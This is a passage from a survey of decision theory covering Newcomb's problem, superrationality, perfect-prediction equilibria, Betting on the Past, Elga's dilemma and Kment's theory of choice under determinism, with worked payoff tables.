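The amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argues that the new column headings make no real difference. Newcomb's agent gets the million if and only if the predictor expects her to leave the thousand, but nobody has to form an expectation if the million depends on some process that could serve to predict her choice. One such process is to put a replica of her in the same situation and see what it does. The other prisoner is a rough replica because he faces the same choice. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side, in which each prisoner serves as the other's predictor.

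The prisoners need not be very alike for EDT to favour leaving the thousand, since the threshold is still 50.05%. Lewis would take the thousand even if he were certain that both would choose alike, for the same reason that he would take both boxes. He adds that prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life, so nobody can dismiss Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to matter.

### Exact copies

Two copies of a deterministic computer program, given identical inputs, will always make the same choice. Suppose each copy wants money only for itself, and they are too far apart for any signal to pass between them before they choose. If one copy writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the other writes the same sentence on its own, and neither can make the two boards differ.

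CDT still recommends taking the thousand. If a copy has credence 0.01 that the other will leave it, the expected value under CDT is $10,000 for leaving and $11,000 for taking. Opponents of CDT object that the copy will get $1,000,000 if it leaves the thousand and $1,000 if it takes it, and that CDT's figures depend on counting outcomes in which the copies choose differently. A copy's doubt about which one it is doesn't change CDT's recommendation, because either way leaving the thousand sends the million to the other copy.

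The case also weakens the two-boxer's reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, since each copy's million comes from another player who only wants money for itself. A causal theorist can still say that a copy that leaves the thousand would have been $1,000 richer by taking it, but only by imagining something like a malfunction in one of the computers. Under FDT, both choices change together. The case shows how much an agent must suppose to follow CDT, but it doesn't refute someone who already accepts such suppositions about a perfect predictor.

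Leslie (1991) uses the term "quasi-causing" for what a person can do through an exact double. Someone who wants a bird killed in his double's half of the universe only has to throw a stone in the right way in his own half. Leslie considers this as good as causation for ensuring that things get done, and criticizes Lewis for not accepting the conclusion that his own points support.

### Superrationality

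Players may not have to be copies of each other if reasoning alone determines what they do. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a prisoner's dilemma with twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each player would therefore receive $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

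Hofstadter argued that if reasoning leads to an answer, it leads every rational player to the same one, just as two children in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. The players will therefore either all cooperate and get $57 each or all defect and get $19 each, and they all prefer $57. Hofstadter calls players *superrational* if they are rational, depend on one another to be rational, depend on one another to depend on this, and so on. A superrational player cooperates even if the others' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes. She thinks the others have already followed the same reasoning as her, not that her choice changes their answers.

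Of the twenty friends, fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. Some of the cooperators had other reasons, and one had tossed a coin. The result suggests that few players can rely on the others to reason in the same way. It does not count against superrationality, which applies only to players who can.

More seriously, the comparison with arithmetic supports only half of the argument. It shows that rational players will make the same choice, but Lewis could agree and conclude that they will all defect. To conclude that she should cooperate, a player must compare what would happen if reason dictated cooperation with what would happen if it dictated defection. If reason dictates only one of these, supposing that it dictates the other is like supposing that 507 divided by 13 is 49. FDT faces the same problem when it has an agent suppose that her decision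 procedure gives an output it does not give.

Superrational players may also randomise. If two players each cooperate with probability *p*, each can expect

3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²,

which is highest when *p* is 1, so they should cooperate for certain. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire offers twenty people a billion dollars, to be won only if exactly one of them replies. If everyone replies with probability 1/20, there is about a 38% chance that somebody wins. A player whose die tells her not to reply has nothing to lose by replying anyway, but Hofstadter says that she must hold back, as an agent who follows UDT would.

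Superrationality applies to symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and their payoffs are mirror images. *Superrational types* (2018) proves that every symmetric game has at least one superrational outcome. When players have different options or move in turn, the assumption that everyone does the same no longer determines which outcomes to compare.

### When players move in turn

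*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) extends the idea to games in which players take turns. It assumes that if a player had moved differently, earlier players would have foreseen it and might have acted differently, even though the later move does not cause the earlier one. The players look for a course of events that they could all foresee and still bring about.

Fourny (2017), in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, gives the example of a baker, Peter, who can hand Mary a loaf of bread before she decides whether to pay. With the payoffs that Fourny and colleagues use for a game of this form, the possible outcomes are:

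| Outcome | Peter's payoff | Mary's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Peter keeps the loaf** | 0 | 0 |
| **Peter hands it over and Mary pays** | 1 | 1 |
| **Peter hands it over and Mary does not pay** | −1 | 2 |

Game theorists usually solve such games by *backward induction*, which starts with the last choice and treats everything before it as fixed. The new method starts with the first choice and uses two rules. The first rule discards an outcome if a player who foresaw it could make a different move that leads only to remaining outcomes they prefer. Under the second, a player makes a move if its worst remaining outcome is better for them than the best remaining outcome of any other move.

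| | Backward induction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Once Mary has the loaf, she prefers 2 to 1 and does not pay. | If Peter foresaw that Mary would not pay, he would keep the loaf and get 0 instead of −1. Discard that outcome. |
| **Second step** | Peter prefers 0 to −1 and keeps the loaf. | Peter can now get 0 by keeping the loaf or 1 by handing it over, so he hands it over. |
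| **Third step** | None | Mary's only remaining option is to pay. |
| **Payoffs** | 0 for each | 1 for each |

Fourny and colleagues compare the discarded outcome to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller prevents his own birth. If Peter foresees that Mary won't pay, he keeps the loaf, so she never makes the choice he foresaw.

The two methods can give very different outcomes in longer games. Suppose a referee adds dollars to a pot one at a time, up to five, and Peter and Mary take turns choosing whether to take the pot. The other player also gets some money, and the amount is larger the later the game ends. Under backward induction, Peter takes the first dollar. Under perfect prediction, Mary cannot take the pot at two dollars, because Peter would have foreseen this and taken it at one. She cannot take it at four either, because he would have taken it at three. The pot therefore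 grows to five dollars before Peter takes it.

Backward induction also leads to a well-known puzzle in this game. By this reasoning, Peter takes the first dollar because of what rational players would do later. But if rational players always stop at the first dollar, the game can only reach a later turn after someone has been irrational. Fourny and colleagues avoid the puzzle because their method makes no assumptions about turns that the players never reach.

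### Existence, uniqueness and efficiency

Fourny and colleagues prove that their method leaves exactly one outcome, the *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, in any finite game without chance where players see all earlier moves and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. The players must also know that they all reason in this way.

They prove too that the equilibrium is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other outcome is better for every player. A faster version of their procedure makes both results easy to see:

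1. Find the highest remaining payoff for the player whose turn it is, and choose the move that leads towards it.
2. Let *M* be that player's highest remaining payoff after any other move. Discard every outcome that follows another move, and every outcome after the chosen move that gives the player less than *M*.
3. Go to the next player's turn and repeat.

The procedure keeps only one move at each turn, and the player's best outcome always survives, so at least one outcome always remains. Every surviving outcome gives the player more than *M*, and every discarded one gives *M* or less. The equilibrium is therefore better than any discarded outcome for the player whose turn it was when the procedure discarded that outcome.

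Pareto optimality does not guarantee that everyone does better than under backward induction, as Fourny and colleagues acknowledge. If Mary's payoff when Peter keeps the loaf were 3 instead of 0, each method would still lead to the same outcome as before, so she would get 3 under backward induction but only 1 under perfect prediction.

In this variant, the equilibrium also differs from the outcome under UDT. If Mary could choose a policy for Peter to foresee, she would choose not to pay, so that he would keep the loaf and she would get 3. She can't reason this way under perfect prediction, because it excludes any move that would have prevented her from having the choice. The equilibrium therefore requires more than the assumption that Peter's move depends on hers.

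### When players move at the same time

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) adapts the method to simultaneous choices. It assumes that the players are rational and know one another's choices, and that both would still be true if any of them had chosen differently. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player can guarantee at least 1 by defecting, so neither would knowingly accept 0. This eliminates both outcomes in which only one player defects. In the remaining outcomes, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so mutual defection is eliminated too and only mutual cooperation is left.

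In general, the procedure finds the worst surviving payoff for each option, takes the highest of these for each player, and discards any outcome that gives a player less. It then repeats these steps with the outcomes that remain. Symmetry plays no part, so the procedure also works on games such as this one, in which the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
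| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee herself 5 by choosing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee herself 3 by choosing Right. Only the outcomes (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) give both players at least these amounts. Among these outcomes, Top always gives the row player 6 and Left always gives the column player 8, so the second round eliminates all but (6, 8). The row player therefore chooses Top, although Bottom pays her more in every column. Game theory's standard solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only her own. The equilibrium here gives (5, 6), which is worse for both players than (6, 8).

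Fourny calls the surviving outcome a *Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* and proves that a game without ties has at most one, if the players do not randomise. It is always Pareto-optimal, and in a symmetric game it is also the superrational outcome. But some games have none. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve:

| | Straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
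| **Straight** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Swerving guarantees each driver a payoff of 1, so the first round eliminates the crash. Going straight then guarantees 3, but no outcome gives both drivers that much, so no outcome survives and the game has no equilibrium. Superrational drivers would both swerve, but Fourny's stronger assumptions cannot all hold in this game. In a sample of 12 million three-by-three games, about 9 million had an equilibrium.

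Fourny later extended the equilibrium to games where players may not see all earlier moves, in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019). *Equilibria in multiagent online problems with predictions* (2024) also studies players who perfectly predict the total the others will pledge, and compares their situation to Newcomb's problem. It describes such foresight as "hardly plausible in a practical context" but uses it as a limiting case.

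### Two kinds of rationality

A two-boxer can accept all these theorems but object that they assume what is in dispute. Fourny and colleagues call their players "one-boxer-rational", which they define as treating past moves as dependent on one's own. Cooperation between these players is therefore no evidence that a rational agent should take one box. A two-boxer would say that Mary is wrong about what would happen if she didn't pay, because she would still have the loaf.

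Fourny and colleagues answer that there are two ways of being rational. Both kinds of player want the highest payoff for themselves and reason correctly, but they make different assumptions about what would have happened if they had chosen otherwise. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which assumption to make. In *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, Fourny compares the assumption that players choose independently to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Prediction need not be perfect, as long as the players believe it is.

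The papers differ on what kind of dependence this is. Fourny and colleagues equate it with statistical dependence, which would bring their view close to EDT. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny presents a third theory, which keeps CDT's formula but uses counterfactuals that run back from the act to the prediction, as Horgan's argument for one-boxing does. But the players of the sequential games must go further than most one-boxers. Mary pays with the loaf already in her hand, which is like leaving the thousand when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and EDT recommends against that.

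The comparison with geometry addresses the charge of inconsistency, but two consistent geometries cannot both describe the same space. Mary still needs to know whether Peter would have kept the loaf if she had decided not to pay, and she cannot learn this from the consistency of each theory. Fourny also points out that many customers pay even when nobody would punish them for leaving without paying. This supports the theory as a description of behaviour only if those customers would prefer to keep both the loaf and the money. A customer who dislikes cheating bakers has different payoffs, and backward induction also predicts that she will pay.

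## Whether perfect prediction defeats the dominance argument

If Mary considers keeping the loaf without paying, she is considering something Peter would have foreseen and prevented. A two-boxer who faces a perfect predictor also reasons about outcomes that perfect prediction rules out, because each column of her payoff table contains one.

Some people therefore accept the dominance argument if the predictor might be wrong but not if it is sure to be right. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, cites Nozick's 1969 essay and a 1975 paper by Levi on how tempting it is to take one box against an infallible predictor, even for someone who would otherwise take two. The temptation is understandable, since a two-boxer has no chance of getting $1,001,000 if the predictor is perfect. Hubin and Ross discuss the infallible case in *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985).

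### From near-certainty to certainty

Ahmed's *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) calls the split verdict irrational and attributes its appeal to a well-documented cognitive illusion. Ahmed counts a predictor as infallible if it is certain to be correct on this occasion, whether or not it could have been wrong.

The split verdict does look odd, because someone who gives it reverses her choice over a difference that is unimportant on either theory. If the predictor's accuracy falls from 100% to 99.9999%, EDT's value for taking one box falls from $1,000,000 to $999,999, and its value for taking both rises from $1,000 to $1,001. CDT's values need not change at all.

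The illusion is probably the certainty effect, which Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* also discusses. People tend to give too much weight to the last step towards certainty. For example, they may pay far more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 2% to 1%, although both cuts reduce the risk equally. This could explain why the split verdict is popular, but it is a mistake only if certainty makes no real difference here.

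Ahmed has another argument, which Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, summarise. Any Newcomb problem can be described as a lottery between a predictor that is certainly right and one that is certainly wrong. If the ordinary predictor is right 99% of the time, the lottery looks like this:

| | Certainly right (99%) | Certainly wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
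| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Anyone who would take one box against a perfect predictor seems to accept the amounts in the first column. If we weight the columns by their probabilities, one box is worth $990,000 and both boxes are worth $11,000, as under EDT. So they should also take one box against the ordinary predictor.

Sandgren and Williamson answer that a causal theorist may not use these columns, because the agent's own act helps to make the predictor right or wrong. That is a good answer if the lottery is only a way of describing a single predictor. But if someone really drew lots yesterday between a machine that always forecasts correctly and one that always errs, the agent has no influence over which machine made the forecast. A defender of the split verdict would have to take one box here, yet take both against a single machine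 that errs 1% of the time, although she is 99% confident in the forecast in both cases. To justify this, she needs to say that the right choice depends on whether a mismatch is possible, rather than on how confident she is.

### Whether anyone could face the problem

Some critics reply that nobody could face a perfect predictor and a real choice at once. Several letter-writers in Gardner's column gave physical reasons. George Fredericks, a physicist, objected that the predictor would have to know about every light signal that was going to reach the agent's eyes, and so gather information faster than light. This objection is a problem for a predictor that models the agent's whole situation, but not for one that checks only the agent's age and happens to be right about everyone.

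Another physicist, Mohan Kalelkar, questioned the dominance argument by suggesting that the million may be neither in the box nor absent until someone looks, just as an electron may not go through one slit or the other. Nozick replied that it would then matter a great deal whether someone had been staring into the box from the far side for a week, and that this does not seem to matter.

Other readers thought that reliable prediction rules out free will and therefore choice. Nozick answered that it does not even imply determinism, since a predictor might see the future. Determinism is not clearly a threat to free will either, because someone whose actions are caused by good reasons may have little to complain about. Isaac Asimov wrote that he would take both boxes as a gesture in favour of free will, even if it meant losing the million. Nozick remarked that nobody had made the matching case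 for taking one box, which either wins a million dollars or shows that the predictor is fallible.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie claimed that the paradoxical situation, as people intend it, "simply cannot occur". In *against newcomb*, thiagovscoelho (2025) quotes this and adds that anyone who believes she is in Newcomb's problem should reconsider. But theories of choice are meant to guide people based on what they believe, so they should also guide an agent who is wrong about the predictor. Mackie's claim would eliminate the problem only if no reasonable person could believe she was in it.

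Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson argue that the problem is ill-formed because the circumstances that define it generate a regress. If the trouble is that the agent's choice is partly a choice about a prediction of that same choice, the predictor can instead forecast a bodily movement, such as whether she will raise her hand. The rules can then attach a prize to each movement.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue instead that the usual statement does not specify which of two games the agent is playing. (Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said that he would take one box and saw no point in fighting a godlike being.) Let *y* be her act and *g* the forecast. The probability of any combination is

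P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*).

In one game, the predictor fixes P(*g* | *y*), the accuracy of its forecasts, and the agent fixes P(*y*), where *g* is the forecast and *y* is her choice. Against a perfect predictor, she does best by taking one box. In the other game, the predictor fixes P(*g*) and the agent fixes P(*y* | *g*), which must be the same for both forecasts because she can't see which one the predictor made. If it forecasts one box with probability *q*, she does best by taking both, for an average payoff of 1,000,000*q* + 1,000.

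The chooser generally cannot face a predictor that does better than chance and also choose independently of its forecast. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time for each act, and she takes one box half the time. She then takes one box in 99% of the cases where the predictor expected it and in 1% of the others, so her act is not independent of the forecast. The same conflict arises for any accuracy above 50%, unless she is certain to perform one of the acts. Wolpert and Benford conclude that perfect accuracy is irrelevant to the problem.

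A two-boxer doesn't need the second game, however. She can accept that her act and the forecast are correlated because an earlier trait influences both, and still hold that her act doesn't influence the forecast. Wolpert and Benford deliberately avoid causation because they consider it too controversial, so neither of their games represents this position.

Howard Sobel objected in 1988 that someone who regards herself as free to take one box or both must treat a false prediction as possible, but a false prediction is impossible if the predictor is infallible. Sandgren and Williamson reply that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that people who accept determinism contradict themselves whenever they deliberate. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature already settle what everyone will do, so in a sense there is always an infallible predictor in the background. The comparison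 also answers Mackie, because a reasonable person can believe in determinism.

### Betting on the Past

Ahmed turned this thought into a counterexample to CDT, known as Betting on the Past. In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy tells Suzie that she must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determined that she would take Bet 2. Suzie is a soft determinist. She believes that the past and the laws determine her act but that she is still free, at least in the sense that a theory of choice should be able to advise her.

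| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | $10 | −$1 |
| **Bet 2** | $1 | −$10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 1, then the past did not determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she chooses, and it seems obvious that she should take Bet 2.

But she has no influence over the distant past or the laws, and Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false. Bet 1 therefore causally dominates Bet 2. If her credence in P is *q*, then

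CEV(Bet 1) = 10*q* − (1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 1

CEV(Bet 2) = *q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 10.

CDT favours Bet 1 by $9 whatever *q* is, so it recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, except that the truth of P takes the place of the million. But it needs no extraordinary predictor, and a causal theorist cannot object that someone has rewarded irrational people in advance, since nobody arranged the distant past with these bets in mind.

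The trouble comes from how CDT evaluates an act the agent will not perform. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, if anything in a deterministic world were different now, either something would violate the laws or the distant past would be different. Causal theorists usually accept the violation. Suppose P is true. To imagine Suzie taking Bet 1, they keep the past as it was and add a tiny miracle just before she acts, perhaps a neuron that fires in violation of the laws. P is still true in this scenario because it concerns the laws of the actual world, so she wins $10, which she could do only if the actual laws failed.

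*Decision-making under determinism* describes the general difficulty. Under CDT, an agent holds fixed whatever she can't causally affect, including the past and the laws of nature. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together determine her act, so she can't hold both fixed and vary what she does.

Cian Dorr defends counterfactuals that hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, and *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* notes that a version of CDT built on them gives the verdicts Ahmed wants. On this view, if Suzie had acted otherwise, the distant past would have been slightly different, and so would the truth value of P. Kment shows that a small change to the bet brings the problem back. The new proposition is that the laws, whatever they are, together with the state the world was actually in yesterday, determine that Suzie takes Bet 2. Because Dorr's counterfactuals hold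 the laws fixed, the truth of this proposition doesn't vary with her choice, so Bet 1 dominates again. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) offers a theory on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different if she had acted otherwise.

Joyce denies that Suzie faces a decision at all. On this view, people in a deterministic world can make real choices as long as what they care about doesn't turn on the very facts that settle their acts. In Betting on the Past it does, so there is nothing Suzie ought to do. Sandgren and Williamson answer with another pair of bets:

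| | P, which determines that she takes Bet 2 | Q, which determines that she takes Bet 1 | R, which determines that she takes Bet 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | $0 | −$100 | $200 |
| **Bet 2** | $100 | $0 | $0 |

Barbara is practically certain of Q, and Ian of R. Under the laws of nature, Bet 2 can pay only $100. Bet 1 would probably lose Barbara $100 but win Ian $200, so Barbara should take Bet 2 and Ian should take Bet 1. If neither faced a decision, decision theory would have to allow each of them to take either bet. This seems a good reason to want a theory that recommends an option even when the past has settled the choice.

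### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a large family of theories cannot handle such cases the way causal theorists would like. The proof uses two situations in which an agent either raises her hand or keeps it down. She is more than 50% confident in D, a deterministic theory such as Newtonian mechanics.

In Betting on the Laws, she gets one unit of value if she raises her hand and D is true, or if she keeps it down and D is false. Surely she should raise it. In Newcomb on the Past, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large prize *M* if H is true and a small prize *T* if she keeps her hand down. She can't influence H, so keeping her hand down is the dominant choice.

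EDT and the standard versions of CDT all evaluate an act by its expected value on the supposition that she performs it, although they understand supposition differently. Suppose that some theory of this kind gives the following probabilities:

| | D and H | D but not H | H but not D | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supposing she raises her hand** | *a* | 0 | *b* | *c* |
| **Supposing she keeps it down** | 0 | *e* | *d* | *f* |

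The zeros stand for impossible combinations, since D and H together entail that she raises her hand, and D without H entails that she doesn't. Now compare her options in each situation:

1. In Betting on the Laws, raising her hand is worth *a* and keeping it down is worth *d* + *f*. If she should raise it, *a* is greater than *d* + *f*, and therefore greater than *d*.
2. In Newcomb on the Past, raising it is worth *M*(*a* + *b*) and keeping it down is worth *Md* + *T*. If keeping it down is better however small *T* is, *a* + *b* is at most *d*, and therefore *a* is at most *d*.

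These requirements contradict each other, so a causal theorist must stop betting on the theory she believes, stop two-boxing in Newcomb on the Past, or stop evaluating acts by supposition. As she becomes more confident in D, H becomes a more reliable forecast of what she will do, so Newcomb on the Past approaches the case of a perfect predictor.

Standard CDT fails the first test. According to Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, standard CDT requires people to deny Newtonian physics however confident they are that it is true. The problem again comes from the imagined miracle. If a deterministic theory is true and an agent is going to endorse it, she could have denied it only if its laws had failed, in which case her denial would have been correct.

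In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) replies to Elga that an agent need not act on the same probabilities in both situations. The prizes on offer affect what she expects herself to do, which affects what she thinks a predictor has forecast. Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. At first she is 75% confident that she will stay and that an excellent predictor has foreseen it.

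In the first of two problems, the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. Staying is worth $7.50 by the causal calculation, and going $3.75. She therefore leans towards staying, which makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and she ends up certain to stay. In the second problem, a predictor has paid $20 into her bank account if it expected her to stay, and there is another $5 in Secaucus either way. Going is better by $5 whatever the predictor did, so she ends up certain to go.

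She starts from the same credences in each problem, but deliberation takes them in opposite directions. The credences she ends up with in the second problem would not support staying in the first. If she faced both problems at once, Fusco would add the payoffs together:

| | Predictors expected her to stay | Predictors expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Hoboken** | $30 | $0 |
| **Go to Secaucus** | $25 | $20 |

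Neither act dominates now. With her initial credences, staying is worth $22.50 and going is worth $23.75, so she goes. Her choice is consistent with two-boxing.

Against Newcomb's perfect predictor, Fusco's agent still takes both boxes and becomes certain while deliberating that she will get only $1,000. Fusco's reply is a good defence against the charge that CDT places incompatible requirements on one agent, but it does not help Suzie. Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 at every credence, so nothing she learns about herself while deliberating can make CDT recommend the winning bet.

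### Disregarding outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson do want Suzie to win her dollar. In their Selective Causal Decision Theory, an agent sets aside, before calculating, any outcome she knows could come about only through a violation of the laws, because trying to bring it about would be wishful.

In their opening example, Simone is 99% confident of a proposition about the past which, together with the laws of nature, determines that she will refuse a certain bet. If she accepts the bet, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT values accepting at $9,899.90. But the laws of nature rule out her accepting the bet and winning, so the only result of accepting worth considering is the loss of $10, and she should refuse.

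To apply the theory, the agent goes through three steps for each act A:

1. Find the states in which doing A would break the laws.
2. Revise her credences on the assumption that none of those states obtains.
3. Calculate the causal expected value of A with the revised credences.

When Suzie evaluates Bet 1, she ignores the state in which P is true, so the only remaining outcome is a loss of $1. When she evaluates Bet 2, she ignores the state in which P is false, so the only remaining outcome is a gain of $1. A causal theorist normally uses the same credences for every act, so she can ignore a state only if she ignores it for all of them. This theory lets her ignore a state for one act but not for another.

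In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, every outcome is consistent with the laws of nature, so Selective CDT agrees with CDT and recommends taking both boxes. With a perfect predictor, the recommendation depends on why the prediction must match the act. If the agent knows that a mismatch would break the laws of nature, she ignores the possibility that the opaque box is empty when she evaluates one-boxing, and the possibility that it is full when she evaluates two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so she should take one box. If she is sure of a match for some other reason, such as the predictor's flawless record, she may consider all four outcomes and take both boxes. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the theory can recommend two-boxing in every Newcomb problem, and the case where a mismatch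 would break the laws supports that doubt.

The values in that case are the same as EDT's. Sandgren and Williamson insist that their reasoning is still causal, because the agent ignores an outcome because aiming at it is futile, not because her act is evidence against it. The same reasoning lets them reply to Ahmed that a tiny loss of confidence can matter if it changes an outcome from impossible to merely unlikely.

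Sandgren and Williamson are less sure how confident an agent must be that an outcome breaks the laws. They consider requiring certainty, high confidence or knowledge, but do not choose among them. Requiring 99% confidence would only move the abrupt switch to a lower number, since someone at 99% would take one box and someone at 98.99% would take both. They suggest that the boundary may be vague, so that for some agents there is no definite answer.

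Kment's counterexample uses a coin tossed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Each bet can lawfully win or lose, depending on the coin, so Selective CDT sets no outcomes aside. It then favours Bet 1, whose chance of winning is 0.6*q* + 0.4 by the causal calculation, against 0.6*q* for Bet 2. But taking Bet 1 guarantees that P is false, so it wins only on heads, 40% of the time. Taking Bet 2 guarantees that P is true, so it wins on tails, 60% of the time. The example shows that an agent may need to consider which ways of reaching an outcome are lawful, as well as whether the outcome itself is.

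### A restricted dominance principle

Kment's own theory handles the coin. An agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision does not affect, including the laws, and should evaluate each act on the assumption that all these facts leave it possible. Write ◇A for that assumption and K for a full hypothesis about the unaffected facts. The value of an act is then

U(A) = Σ C(K | ◇A) × V(AK).

If the past and the laws determine what Suzie does, Bet 1 is possible only if P is false. She should therefore value it at −$1, or at 40 cents in the version with the coin.

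The theory has a weaker dominance principle. An agent may compare two acts across a set of states only if the states would be the same whichever act she performed, and each state has the same probability whichever act she assumes to be possible. Suppose she believes that the past and the laws of nature determine her choice in Newcomb's problem. If she assumes that one-boxing is possible, she must think that she will take one box and that the million is therefore very probably there, but if she assumes that two-boxing is possible, she must think the million is probably missing. Because these probabilities differ, the weaker principle does not apply, and two-boxing does not dominate.

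If she is certain that nothing determines her choice, then both acts are possible and assuming so tells her nothing about the box. The principle then applies and tells her to take both. The following values assume that her overall credence in the million is one half:

| What she believes about her choice | Accuracy of the predictor | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The past and the laws determine it** | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
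| **The past and the laws determine it** | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| **Nothing determines it** | 99% or 100% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

So Kment rejects the split verdict as Nozick's readers would understand it. For Kment, the right choice depends on determinism and very little on the predictor's accuracy. A committed determinist should take one box even against a fallible predictor, and someone who is sure her choice is undetermined should take both even if she is certain the forecast is right.

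This theory also has an abrupt switch. Suppose an agent comes to believe that the past makes one of her acts 99% likely, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The values of one-boxing and two-boxing stay at $500,000 and $501,000 until she concludes that the past determines her act, and then they jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the jump is reasonable because what she learns by assuming an act to be possible also changes abruptly at that point. That follows from the theory, but someone who finds the jump implausible may take it as a reason to doubt the rule of assuming that an act is possible.

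For an agent who is unsure about determinism, the value of each act is a weighted average of EDT's value and CDT's. The weight on EDT is her credence that the past determines her choice, given that the act is possible. Call her credence in determinism *k*, and suppose that she thinks the two acts equally likely. The weight on EDT is then *k*/(2 − *k*). With a 99% accurate predictor and the figures above, one-boxing comes out ahead when

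979,000 × *k*/(2 − *k*) > 1,000 × (1 − *k*/(2 − *k*)),

which is when *k* exceeds about 0.002. A 0.2% suspicion that determinism is true would be enough to make her take one box. Few people could rule out determinism that firmly, so in practice Kment's compromise is much closer to EDT than its treatment of the pure cases suggests.

The theory may also share EDT's problem with the smoking lesion case. Kment proves that it agrees with EDT whenever the agent is certain that the past and the laws determine her act. So if EDT recommends that a determinist abstain from smoking, the theory does too, and only the tickle defence or something like it can avoid that result.

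The theory can even require an agent to deny a scientific law that she thinks probably true. Suppose she has a 60% credence that L is a true deterministic law and the past determines that she will deny it, a 10% credence that L is true and the past determines that she will assert it, and a 30% credence that L is false and nothing determines what she does. She wants only to speak the truth. She can assert L only in the last two cases, and given those cases, the probability that L is true is one quarter. She can deny L only in the first and third, and given those, the probability that L is false is one third. Kment accepts that she should therefore deny L, although she is 70% confident that it is true. Elga's first case relied on the opposite judgement, which looked obvious, so Kment avoids the dilemma partly by giving that judgement up.

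### Predictors with foreknowledge

A predictor might also be perfect because it sees the future. *Decision and foreknowledge* describes a seer whose prophecies are accurate because the events she foretells generally cause them. If Newcomb's predictor works this way, taking one box causes the earlier forecast and so puts the million in the box. CDT then recommends taking one box, and the causal dominance argument doesn't apply because the agent's choice influences what the box contains.

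Suppose instead that an oracle reveals part of the future by telling a soldier that he will not survive tomorrow's battle. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether he should stop giving weight to outcomes in which he lives, since his survival need not break any law of nature. If he should, the same reasoning would favour taking one box against any predictor whose success the agent regards as equally settled. If not, an agent facing such a predictor may still give weight to the outcome in which she receives $1,001,000, even though she is certain it will never happen.

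Newcomb thought he had found a problem with explaining the predictor by backward causation. In his example, the predictor writes down a whole number, and the agent wins the million only if the number is prime. Her choice surely cannot make a number prime. Nozick replied that it does not have to, because her choice would affect which number the predictor wrote.

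## Whether one theory can meet both demands

In Newcomb's problem, a theory can forbid causally dominated acts and still recommend a ratifiable act. Dynamic consistency and self-endorsement are harder to combine with a ban on dominated acts. If the predictor responds to the agent's plans or to the theory she follows, a theory with this ban will tell her to drop the plan it earlier ranked best, or to switch to a different theory.

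### Dominance and ratifiability

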